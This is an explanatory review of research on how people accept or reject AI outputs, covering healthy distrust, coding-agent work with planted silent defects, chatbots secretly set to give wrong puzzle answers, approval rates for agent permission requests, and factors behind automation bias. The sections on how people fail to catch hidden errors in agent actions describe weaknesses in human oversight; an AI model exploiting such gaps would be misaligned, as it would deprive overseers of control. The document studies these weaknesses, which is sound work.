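Someone who rejects a right output may still have had good reason to doubt it. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues argue in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) that distrust is sometimes appropriate, and that research on trustworthy AI has neglected this possibility. Their example is a system that estimates a person's risk of illness. If an insurer uses it to raise someone's premiums, that person may justifiably distrust it even if independent agencies have certified it, because the insurer profits from overestimating the risk.

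She distrusts how the insurer uses the system as well as its accuracy. Paaßen and colleagues define healthy distrust as a careful or negative stance, partly rational and partly emotional, towards a particular use of AI in its social setting. None of the measures of reliance covers this kind of distrust. In the table of 100 outputs, rejecting a right output always counts as a mistake, even when a claimant rejects it because she objects to having software decide her case at all, which is not a mistake about its accuracy.

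Healthy distrust can coexist with trust. A person may trust a system to do what its developers trained it for and distrust it beyond that. This is close to deliberative trust, and the quiz team that muted an agent but kept reading its suggestions seems to have combined the two attitudes this way. Paaßen and colleagues add that distrust must rest on trust in something else. A doctor can have a healthy distrust of an AI system's diagnosis because she trusts her own experience of the disease. A computer scientist with no medical knowledge might distrust the same diagnosis because of a flaw in the image.

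Paaßen and colleagues cite research in which distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual situations, where routine strategies worked less well. But they also report Mayo's description of a distrustful mindset as a "double-edged sword", because it makes people more sensitive to disinformation but also more likely to disbelieve correct information. In signal detection terms, we would expect the second effect if general suspicion mainly changed people's response bias.

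Reflexive rejection is suspicion that does not depend on any reason. Suppose that two officers overrule the software when it correctly refuses a self-employed person's claim. The first knows that the software often misreads business accounts. She accepts its decisions about pensioners, and would accept those about self-employed people if the supplier fixed the fault. The second has overruled the software whenever she could since hearing about one bad mistake last year. Any measure would count both rejections as under-reliance, but only the second officer would also reject decisions about pensioners and keep overruling the software after the repair.

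Paaßen and colleagues also count a person's intuition that something is wrong as healthy distrust, even before the person can say what it is. They have a point, since a claimant may sense unfair treatment long before anyone has the statistics to prove it. But such an intuition is hard to tell from prejudice against machines, and they accept that healthy distrust could deprive people of useful systems. They answer that delaying adoption is worth it for many current uses of AI, given past cases of discrimination and surveillance. That argument is more convincing for a new system that scores benefit claimants than for a clot detector with a good record, where delay also harms patients.

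## Accepting answers from language models and work from AI agents

A clot detector checks one kind of scan for clots, so a hospital can compare its findings with later diagnoses and estimate how often it errs. It is harder to know how far to trust a language model, a program such as ChatGPT that writes a reply to almost any request.

A language model's answers look finished whether or not they are right. Suppose a benefits officer asks one to write a letter explaining to a claimant why she does not qualify. If the letter gives the wrong savings limit, it will be just as polite and well organised as a correct one. A colleague who was unsure of the limit might have put a question mark beside it.

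A language model's reliability also varies from task to task. The officer might see it summarise a hundred tenancy agreements without a mistake, but this would be weak evidence that it can apply the rules on pensions.

AI agents add another difficulty because they hand over completed work. An agent might read a claimant's documents, look up her rent, update her record and draft a letter, while the officer might see only the letter. If the agent took the rent from another tenant's file, the letter might still look normal. To find the error, the officer would have to retrace the agent's steps, which she didn't see.

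### An experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check a coding agent's work. Their 36 participants used the agent to write six short Python functions for tasks such as merging class timetables and adding up members' bills. Participants could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, but their instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functionality.

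Each participant received correct code in two of the tasks. In two others, the code had a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not detect. In the last two, the code failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem.

Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they found and repaired only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. (The total would have been 72, but one participant did nothing on the final task.) In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds, so a member with a £50 charge and a £50 refund still owed £50. Nine of 12 participants caught this. In the timetable task, the code was supposed to merge overlapping classes but also merged classes that ran back to back, and only 1 of 12 caught it. Because some defects were much harder to find than others, the 39 per cent figure depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

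Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each person's checking got:

| How the task ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one present | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |
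| Repaired the defect | 28 |

In 37 of the 43 misses, the participant had done more than the minimum. Some asked the agent to check its own work, which looks like verification in a session log but isn't an independent check. One successful participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code treated capital and small letters alike, tested this, and saw the code fail. Participants who produced evidence of a defect without recognising it did not show strong automation bias, because they did not knowingly disregard the evidence.

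Skill in Python seemed to help. Beginners repaired 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Feeling careful and catching errors

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had missed a silent defect. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had caught the defect.

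Participants' high confidence was understandable at the start, because they probably didn't expect that half of the agent's solutions that initially passed the checks would be wrong. But after the first three tasks they saw how their solutions had done, and their average confidence on tasks with silent defects barely fell, from 4.17 to 4.09. They repaired 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, so their confidence was somewhat better founded by then, though only because their checking had improved.

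The participants went beyond the required checks about 91 per cent of the time in both rounds, but they recognised the defect more often in the second. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap in the questions. A programmer at work may never learn that an earlier solution was wrong, so may not have this reason to improve.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked, and these ratings were more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. The ratings were less useful for comparing different people, because those who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. Participants also gave the ratings at the end of each task, so finding a defect could have made them feel more thorough.

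People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. They spent 62 per cent of the time not typing when they repaired the defect, compared with 43 per cent when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measured oversight by keystrokes could easily conclude that the more careful reviewers were idle.

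### After a visible failure

Seeing the agent make an obvious mistake did not appear to make participants check its next piece of work more carefully. They caught 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40 per cent of those that came after it. This comparison is weak because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure.

The effect may depend on timing. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. If this pattern is real, people relax again after a single success. That would fit the 1993 flight simulation, in which people monitored an automated routine much better when its reliability kept changing.

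Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin. The group with a task in between had only six people. The two groups also had different mixes of tasks, although the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. The reported figures also disagree slightly, since the groups' 12 and 1 catches add up to 13 in 35 tasks, but the 40 per cent reported for silent defects after a visible failure implies 14. If the missing catch belonged to the smaller group, its score would be 2 of 11, and a standard test that treats each task separately would no longer find a significant difference.

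### Choosing not to check, and finding out later

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted an output without evaluating it closely. Some had chosen to do this. One knew it was happening and called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Another readily accepted AI output when little was at stake but would not use it directly for a high-value task.

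Others noticed only afterwards. One said that when they were really busy they might not realise they had stopped thinking about the output. Another said that discovering an AI system had cited an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it".

Trust may be deliberative when someone chooses to skip checks on unimportant work and could say which work that is. It was probably default trust if someone learned from a fake citation that they had not been checking. A third interviewee seems to have moved from deliberative to default trust. They examined the system's work at first, decided it was doing a good job, and then became "mindless".

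The interviews probably understate how common unnoticed lapses are. People can recall a lapse only if they noticed it at the time or discovered it later, so the interviews omit cases in which a wrong output caused no visible trouble.

Even a deliberate choice can rest on a mistake about what has already been checked. One participant in the experiment said they had put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, which is reasonable if a check is worth making only when it prevents enough loss. Another assumed, despite the instructions, that the code was correct because it had passed the automatic checks. This participant also underestimated the chance of an error, so they could not have judged correctly whether another check was worthwhile.

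### Cognitive surrender

Programming errors can be hard to see even for someone who looks for them. In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) instead used short puzzles that most people can solve if they think for long enough. They define *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberate reasoning. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, which is handing over a task strategically, such as by using a calculator.

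Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time.

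People working alone answered 45.8 per cent of the questions correctly. People with the chatbot answered 71.0 per cent correctly when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They were also more confident (77 compared with 65 on a scale of 0 to 100), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The 79.8 per cent figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people working alone got more than half the questions wrong. Many of those who followed wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. To find out whose answers the advice changed, Shaw and Nave would have needed to record each person's answer before giving the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did in their hotel review experiment.

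The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm, but it includes questions on which people never opened the chat. If people who consulted the chatbot were as good at the puzzles as everyone else, its wrong answers lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each question. The time limit cut accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Under the same limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice were right 71.3 per cent of the time when its answer was correct and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. Relying on a chatbot that is usually right would therefore be sensible under a deadline. Participants did not know that this chatbot was wrong about half the time, and experience with ordinary chatbots had probably led them to expect better.

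In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0 per cent among participants without rewards or feedback. They also rejected less of the right advice, 7.8 per cent compared with 12.4. The pooled rates give a signal detection sensitivity of about 1.22 with rewards and feedback and 0.31 without, so the participants who received them were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Because they received both, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

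Wrong advice still lowered scores considerably. Every participant also answered one question without the chatbot. Of those with rewards and feedback, 64.2 per cent got it right, but they scored 45.5 per cent on questions where the chatbot was wrong, a drop of almost 19 points. For the others the drop was about 12 points, from 42.4 to 30.7 per cent. Rewards and feedback raised scores in every condition, but they did not narrow the gap between scores with wrong advice and scores without the chatbot.

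Across the experiments, people who consulted wrong advice adopted it in 73.2 per cent of cases, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In another 19.7 per cent, people rejected the advice and answered correctly, which Shaw and Nave counted as offloading. In the remaining cases, people rejected the advice but still got the answer wrong.

These labels do not fit the definitions well. A participant who earned nothing for a right answer might have decided the puzzle was not worth her time and let the chatbot do it. That is a strategic choice, but it is labeled surrender if the chatbot was wrong. A participant who ignored the chatbot's answer and solved the puzzle herself has arguably offloaded nothing. The experiments are good evidence that people often adopt wrong answers they could have corrected, but they don't show the participant's attitude in each case.

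### What workers report about their own thinking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants gave 936 examples of tasks and said they had thought critically in 555 of them, or 59 per cent.

Many of the 319 participants described ordinary checks of AI output. One teacher who wanted a picture about hand washing noticed that the generated image had no soap dispensers, so she changed her request and got a better image. About a third of participants said they compared outputs with outside sources, and 23 said they checked sources that the AI tool had cited.

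In a survey, people reported critical thinking less often when they were more confident that the AI tool could do the task, and more often when they were more confident in their own ability. The survey cannot show that confidence in AI causes people to think less critically. Someone may be confident because she has checked the tool's work many times and found no errors, which would also be a good reason to check less.

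People were not necessarily careless in the other 41 per cent of tasks. Some were routine or unimportant, and, as Lee and colleagues point out, a person may judge an answer carefully and then use it without editing it. But the survey began with examples of critical thinking, such as verifying a piece of code, which may have led people to report more of it than they otherwise would.

People may be able to tell when they have checked more than usual, so their reports of effort have some value. But the experiment with programmers also suggests that a worker who honestly remembers checking an answer may have rerun the supplied example, as many of the programmers did, and learned nothing about the error.

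### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents leave a more direct record, because many ask permission before they run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the requests switched off. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

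As in the benefits office, a high approval rate does not show how carefully anyone reviewed the requests. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they aren't passive in general. But a user may reject a harmless plan because she wants a different design, so the rejection rate and the approval rate measure different things.

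A test with planted errors is more informative because the right response is known. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5 per cent refused when it came after 50 or more requests.

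The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, since they were not working on their own projects and could not lose their own data. The decline over a session looks like complacency, but it could also arise because people who click through requests quickly may reach their fiftieth sooner. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous command at random. Even so, a refusal rate of 17 per cent early in a session is very low for a clearly dangerous command.

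Some testers may have read the command without understanding it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from earlier research on permission requests that showing people a request does not ensure that they understand it or consider its consequences. A coding agent's requests are harder to assess than a phone app's request to use the camera, because the agent chooses its commands as it works and the user may never have seen a similar one.

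### Stepping in instead of approving

Users who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users interrupted Claude Code in 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in around 9 per cent. The share of sessions in which users approved everything automatically also rose with experience, from about 20 per cent to over 40 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve actions one at a time, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs attention.

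This is plausible, and an experienced user who knows when to step in would have deliberative trust. But Claude Code asked for approval by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users who wanted it from the start and took time to find the setting.

The interruption rate is also hard to interpret, because an agent can do more in one turn when it doesn't have to stop for permission. If a beginner's agent takes 5 actions per turn and an experienced user's takes 20, the beginner interrupts once per 100 actions and the experienced user about once per 220, even though the experienced user's rate per turn is almost twice as high.

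*SWE-chat* (2026) provides evidence from outside the company, drawn from real users' coding sessions. Users interrupted the agent in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns and pushed back against its response after roughly 46 per cent of prompts. The rate of pushback was about the same in "vibe coding" sessions, where the user leaves all the code writing to the agent, so these users were still paying attention to at least part of what the agent did.

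However, vibe coding introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote code together and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that users who push back often can still miss hidden errors, because a security flaw, unlike a misplaced button, may have no visible effect until somebody exploits it.

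*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers about their oversight of agents and found that those who gave agents more autonomy also more often approved actions without close review. This is the opposite of what we would expect if experienced users replaced approval with more careful checks elsewhere. One exception was inspecting diffs, which show exactly which lines an agent has changed.

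Developers who carefully reviewed finished code were not clearly more careful when approving their agents' actions. Of 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among 97 others, the figure was 67 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures are self-reported, and some of the careful reviewers may have approved actions without close review because they expected to see the result later.

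Experienced users seem to want agents to check in sometimes, but not constantly. In a survey of 21 such users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and another 2 only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. Stepping in when needed does little to catch such bugs, because the user must first notice that something is wrong.

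Researchers could test Anthropic's explanation by planting errors in sessions that run without approval requests and counting how many users stop the agent in time. Some of the errors should be impossible to undo. A developer who reviews the finished code can still reverse a bad edit, but can't take back a password that the agent has sent to an outside server.

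## Features of systems and tasks that encourage unchecked acceptance

Systems and tasks can encourage unchecked acceptance by drawing people's attention elsewhere, making a useful check take more effort, or strengthening the belief that the machine is reliable. For example, a developer may stop reading an AI agent's permission requests because they are busy with other work, find the commands too hard to assess, or have concluded that the agent rarely does anything dangerous. People have good reason to check a machine less if they correctly believe it is reliable, but distracted people check less regardless of its error rate.

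### Trust after successes and failures

People generally trust a machine more after it succeeds and less after it fails, and failures have the larger effect. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe a 1992 experiment in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days. Their trust rose slowly while a pump worked and dropped sharply both times it failed.

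Yang and colleagues studied more frequent failures. They showed 75 people 150 pictures and then asked them, 40 times, which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, participants chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether that choice was right and rated their trust in the aid. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Again, failures changed trust more than successes did.

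This asymmetry can make people lose trust in a machine that is usually right. Suppose each success adds 1 point to a user's trust and each failure removes 5. Over ten recommendations, trust in a machine that is right nine times rises by 4 points, while trust in one that is right eight times falls by 2.

The same mistake by the aid also lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong, which Yang and colleagues call outcome bias. The aid's successes raised trust more when participants had first chosen the wrong picture. Yang and colleagues attribute this to another bias, the contrast effect, but it could be reasonable, because a machine that succeeds where you failed gives you better evidence that it can help you than one that agrees with what you already knew.

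These participants found out after every trial whether they had answered correctly. A benefits officer rarely gets such feedback, so her trust could keep rising while the software gets worse.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether early errors matter when nobody points them out. The 2,784 participants each checked ten AI suggestions about figures in company reports. The first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all incorrect for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven. Anyone who overlooked the early errors had no reason to lose trust, so the result does not show that people forgive failures.

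### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people check less as their trust grows, a better machine could lead to worse decisions. Dell’Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from the records of people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell’Acqua knew which candidates were good at mathematics.

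Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations that were right about 75, about 85 or more than 99 per cent of the time, and they knew how accurate their own system was. The recruiters judged 12 practice applications with feedback, then 32 more without feedback. The table shows approximate results for those 32 applications, adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| Accuracy of the AI | Decisions that agreed with the AI | Time per application | Correct decisions |
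|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the 85 per cent AI "fell asleep at the wheel", but they spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI were the unusual group, spending ten seconds longer. They did not click on significantly more sections of each application, so they may have spent the extra time thinking about the same information, perhaps when they disagreed with the AI.

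The 75 and 85 per cent groups differed by only one percentage point in correct decisions, which could easily be chance. On a ten-point score that also reflected the recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

Collins (2024) notes in *Human-AI collaboration* that the better AI would have been right 85 per cent of the time on its own. Recruiters who used it would have done much better by accepting all its recommendations, so their main problem was under-reliance. Even recruiters with the nearly perfect AI rejected about 15 per cent of its recommendations, and almost all of those rejections were mistakes.

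The agreement figures are also a poor measure of how often people followed the AI. If recruiters had ignored the 75 per cent AI, and their errors were unrelated to its errors, they would have agreed with it about 61 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.28). They agreed only 53 per cent of the time. Either they often went against it on purpose, or something is wrong with the measure.

Dell'Acqua also offers a mathematical model in which better AI can lower accuracy. In the model, a person who makes an effort always reaches the right answer, but she makes the effort only when she has enough doubt about the AI's answer. With a more accurate AI she has less doubt, so she stops making the effort and lets the remaining errors through. However, the recruiters who worked alone were right only 72 per cent of the time, so effort did not guarantee a right answer. The experiment is reasonable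 evidence that people spend less time on applications when they believe the AI is better, but poor evidence that an employer should buy worse AI.

### How much of the task the machine takes over

*Degree of automation* is human factors researchers' term for how much of a task a machine takes over. It is higher for software that recommends a decision than for software that only collects the facts, and higher still for software that carries out the decision.

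More automation is thought to improve performance while the machine works and to do more harm when it fails. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, base the idea on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions and had a lower workload, but they were less aware of what was happening and performed worse when the automation failed.

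The harm was most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing an action for them. In the benefits office, an officer whose software only adds up a claimant's income must still think about the rules, but if the software displays "refuse", the officer can sign without thinking about the income or the rules.

The meta-analysis provides only indirect evidence about unchecked acceptance, because it measured performance after a failure by how well people did the task by hand once the automation had stopped working. They might have done badly because they were out of practice, even if they had never accepted a wrong output.

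Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect predicted by the lumberjack model among expert operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant. Crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation coped no worse. They were also better at judging which readings mattered. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

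Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment did not test what happens when the support system itself goes wrong. Only the valve failed, and a procedure system that is working properly should help people deal with a faulty valve. This objection is persuasive. If an officer with good software spots a claimant's forged payslip, we learn little about whether she would notice the software misreading a genuine one.

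They also object that the study had no measure of routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect a difference. The study tested awareness by asking operators which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators' own ratings did support the lumberjack model, suggesting that more automation left operators further "out of the loop".

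These objections weaken the evidence against the effect but add no evidence that it occurs in real control rooms. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they consider the question open. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. If so, researchers can learn little about power plants from laboratory results, and perhaps not much about one control room from studying another.

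### False alarms and misses

A machine that warns people about problems can sound a false alarm or miss a real problem. False alarms should make people more likely to ignore warnings, while misses should make them more likely to keep looking when there is no warning. Researchers often use *compliance* to mean responding to warnings and *reliance*, more narrowly than usual, to mean assuming there is no problem when there is no warning.

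Designers of a program that warns about wrong decisions can usually make it miss fewer of them by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Suppose 20 of 1,000 benefit decisions are wrong, and the office can choose between two settings for such a program.

| Setting | Warnings that are correct | Errors among decisions without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 18 of 118 (15%) | 2 of 882 (0.2%) |
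| Cautious | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 985 (1.0%) |

With the sensitive setting, an officer has good reason to trust the absence of a warning but should examine each warning before acting on it. With the cautious setting, warnings deserve more trust than they do under the sensitive setting, and the absence of a warning deserves less.

She discovers a false alarm whenever she checks a warning and finds nothing wrong, but she discovers a miss only if she opens a file without a warning. So she could learn to doubt the sensitive program within a day, but use the cautious one for years without learning that it misses half of the errors.

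Many experiments do not separate the two kinds of error. In Skitka's, for example, the same students used an aid that missed some events and gave wrong instructions about others. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) separates the errors better. It divided 78 professional data annotators equally between a group without AI, a group with a "restrained" AI designed to avoid false suggestions, and a group with a "zealous" AI designed to miss as little as possible.

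The annotators who used AI did not know which kind of system they had. Many users probably do not know either. Unless someone tells them how the designers set the system, they have to guess whether to focus on checking its suggestions or on looking for what it left out.

### Workload, time pressure and stakes

Users check automation less when other work competes for their attention. In the 1993 flight simulation, for example, participants monitored the gauges well when they had nothing else to do. Automation can reduce workload, but people may not spend the time they save on monitoring. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more, and some found that their workload was about the same as in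 manual driving.

The evidence on time pressure also conflicts. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. In their own experiment, a countdown did not make pathology experts switch from right answers to wrong ones more often, but when experts did switch, the countdown left their estimates further from the truth.

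The conflict may arise because a deadline cuts the time for considering advice as well as the time for checking it. If the software displays one word, accepting it is the quickest thing a hurried officer can do, but if it displays a page of reasons, she may find it quicker to ignore them and go with her first impression. Researchers could test this by varying both the length of the advice and the time limit.

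More time does not necessarily make people better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who spent longer on the task missed fewer errors, after adjustment for other differences, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Some may simply have become more suspicious.

People may also check less when they have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four of the latter gave experts tasks that fitted their work. Five of the studies that found bias used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. (The survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, so its count is approximate.)

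The survey suggests that participants often had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. But experts also know more, so comparing them with non-experts cannot separate the effect of stakes from that of expertise. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus of 75 pence for being among the most accurate tenth, with no clear effect. The reward was small and unlikely, but high stakes do not guarantee careful checking, as the grounding of the *Royal Majesty* shows.

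### The effort of disagreeing

An officer can often accept a decision with one click, but to reject it she may have to write a justification or redo the work. Beck and colleagues tested whether this extra effort discourages people from rejecting wrong outputs. Each screen in their experiment showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a figure that had supposedly come from an AI system. Some participants only had to say whether the figure was correct. Others also had to correct the figure if they said it was wrong.

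People who had to supply a correction rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66, but there was no effect on accuracy in a model that adjusted for differences between participants. Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors and describe the requirement as reducing engagement. In signal detection terms, its clearest effect was to make people more inclined to accept suggestions.

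If accuracy really rose by two percentage points, people must also have become slightly better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so if the requirement made people miss 3 more of every 100 wrong suggestions, for instance, they must have rejected about 9 fewer of every 100 correct ones. People who had to supply the right figure may have looked for it and sometimes found that the AI had been right.

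The difficulty of recognising an error mattered much more than the effort of correcting it. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors that changed the digits of a figure, about 77 per cent of those that gave a figure from the wrong year or category, and only 31 per cent of those they had to recognise by applying the definitions at the bottom of the screen.

Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on right ones. Many of them probably looked for a mistake and failed to recognise it, so not all of the errors they accepted went unchecked.

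### How the advice appears

Users may also accept a decision more readily if they see it before the evidence. An officer who sees the software's "refuse" before she reads the file may look mainly for reasons to refuse. If she reads the file first, she can compare her own answer with the software's and look again if they disagree. But forming her own answer takes time, and she may cling to it even when the software is right.

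People who judge a case first can still be swayed by wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved their estimates about 30 per cent of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners moved about 54 per cent of the way towards an AI system's estimates of cancer risk. These figures do not show whether judging before seeing the advice makes a difference, because everyone had to give a first estimate for the movement to be measured. A proper test would give half of the participants the advice before they looked at the case.

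A pre-filled answer makes acceptance easier because the user only has to confirm it. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't show how much difference the pre-filled figures made. In a 2010 study they cite, annotators' errors were more systematic and less random when they corrected pre-filled labels than when they worked unaided.

Systematic errors make second reviews less useful. Suppose two officers each miss 10 per cent of errors. If they miss them independently, only 1 per cent get past both. But if the same plausible figure in the same box misleads them both, up to 10 per cent get through. The officers would also agree more often, which a manager could mistake for a sign of accuracy.

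Confident wording can make people think a system is more reliable than it is. Dell'Acqua's recruiters may have responded to such wording. Those with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while those with the weaker one read "well" and "some mistakes". Collins suspects that these words mattered more than the percentages. Nobody can tell from the experiment whether they did, but researchers could find out by attaching each description to both systems.

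Those words described the system as a whole. When individual answers all sound equally confident, users cannot tell from the tone which ones to check, but the tone may still reassure them.

A human-like manner might increase acceptance by making people like the system. Beck and colleagues draw on a theory from survey research that liking or similarity can override careful reasoning. Participants who had expressed more favourable attitudes to AI in an earlier survey missed more errors and were less accurate than sceptics. This supports the idea that people's feelings about AI affect how they check it, but it is weak evidence about a human-like manner, because everyone used the same plain interface and people with different attitudes may have differed in other ways.

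### The factors compared

The evidence is strongest for competing tasks and for how successes and failures affect trust. It is weakest for the order and style of advice, where the table gives the most likely direction of the effect.

| Factor | Effect on unchecked acceptance | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| A record of apparent success | Increases it, until the user notices a failure | Belief in reliability |
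| Higher stated accuracy | Increases it, although users may still reject too much | Belief in reliability |
| The machine chooses the action | Probably increases it; disputed for experts in complex settings | Attention |
| Frequent false alarms | Reduce it for warnings | Belief in reliability |
| Frequent misses | Reduce it for silence, if the user discovers them | Belief in reliability |
| Competing tasks | Increase it | Attention |
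| Time pressure | Mixed results | Attention and the cost of checking |
| Little at stake for the user | Probably increases it | Attention |
| Extra work to reject an output | Increases acceptance of right and wrong outputs | The cost of checking, by making its result costly to act on |
| Errors that are hard to recognise | Increase acceptance of wrong outputs, even after a check | The cost of a useful check |
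| Advice before the user's own judgement | Probably increases it | Attention |
| Pre-filled answers | Probably increase it | The cost of checking, compared with confirming |
| Confident wording | Probably increases it | Belief in reliability |
| Human-like manner | May increase it; little direct evidence | Belief in reliability |

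## Measures meant to make users check

An office that wants its officers to catch more of the software's errors can give them explanations, slow them down, warn them, train them or hold them responsible. Any of these measures might help officers tell correct decisions from incorrect ones, or it might only make them reject more of both.

### Explanations

An explanation should help people catch errors by exposing bad reasoning. Suppose the software refuses a claim and gives the reason that the claimant has savings of 40,000 euros. An officer who has just seen a bank statement showing 4,000 euros will know what went wrong.

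In 2021 Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI system's answers helped people judge the tone of reviews or answer questions from a law school admission test. The system was about as accurate as the participants. Together they did better than either did alone, but explanations did not add to this advantage. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest in *To Trust or to Think* that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and do not evaluate its content.

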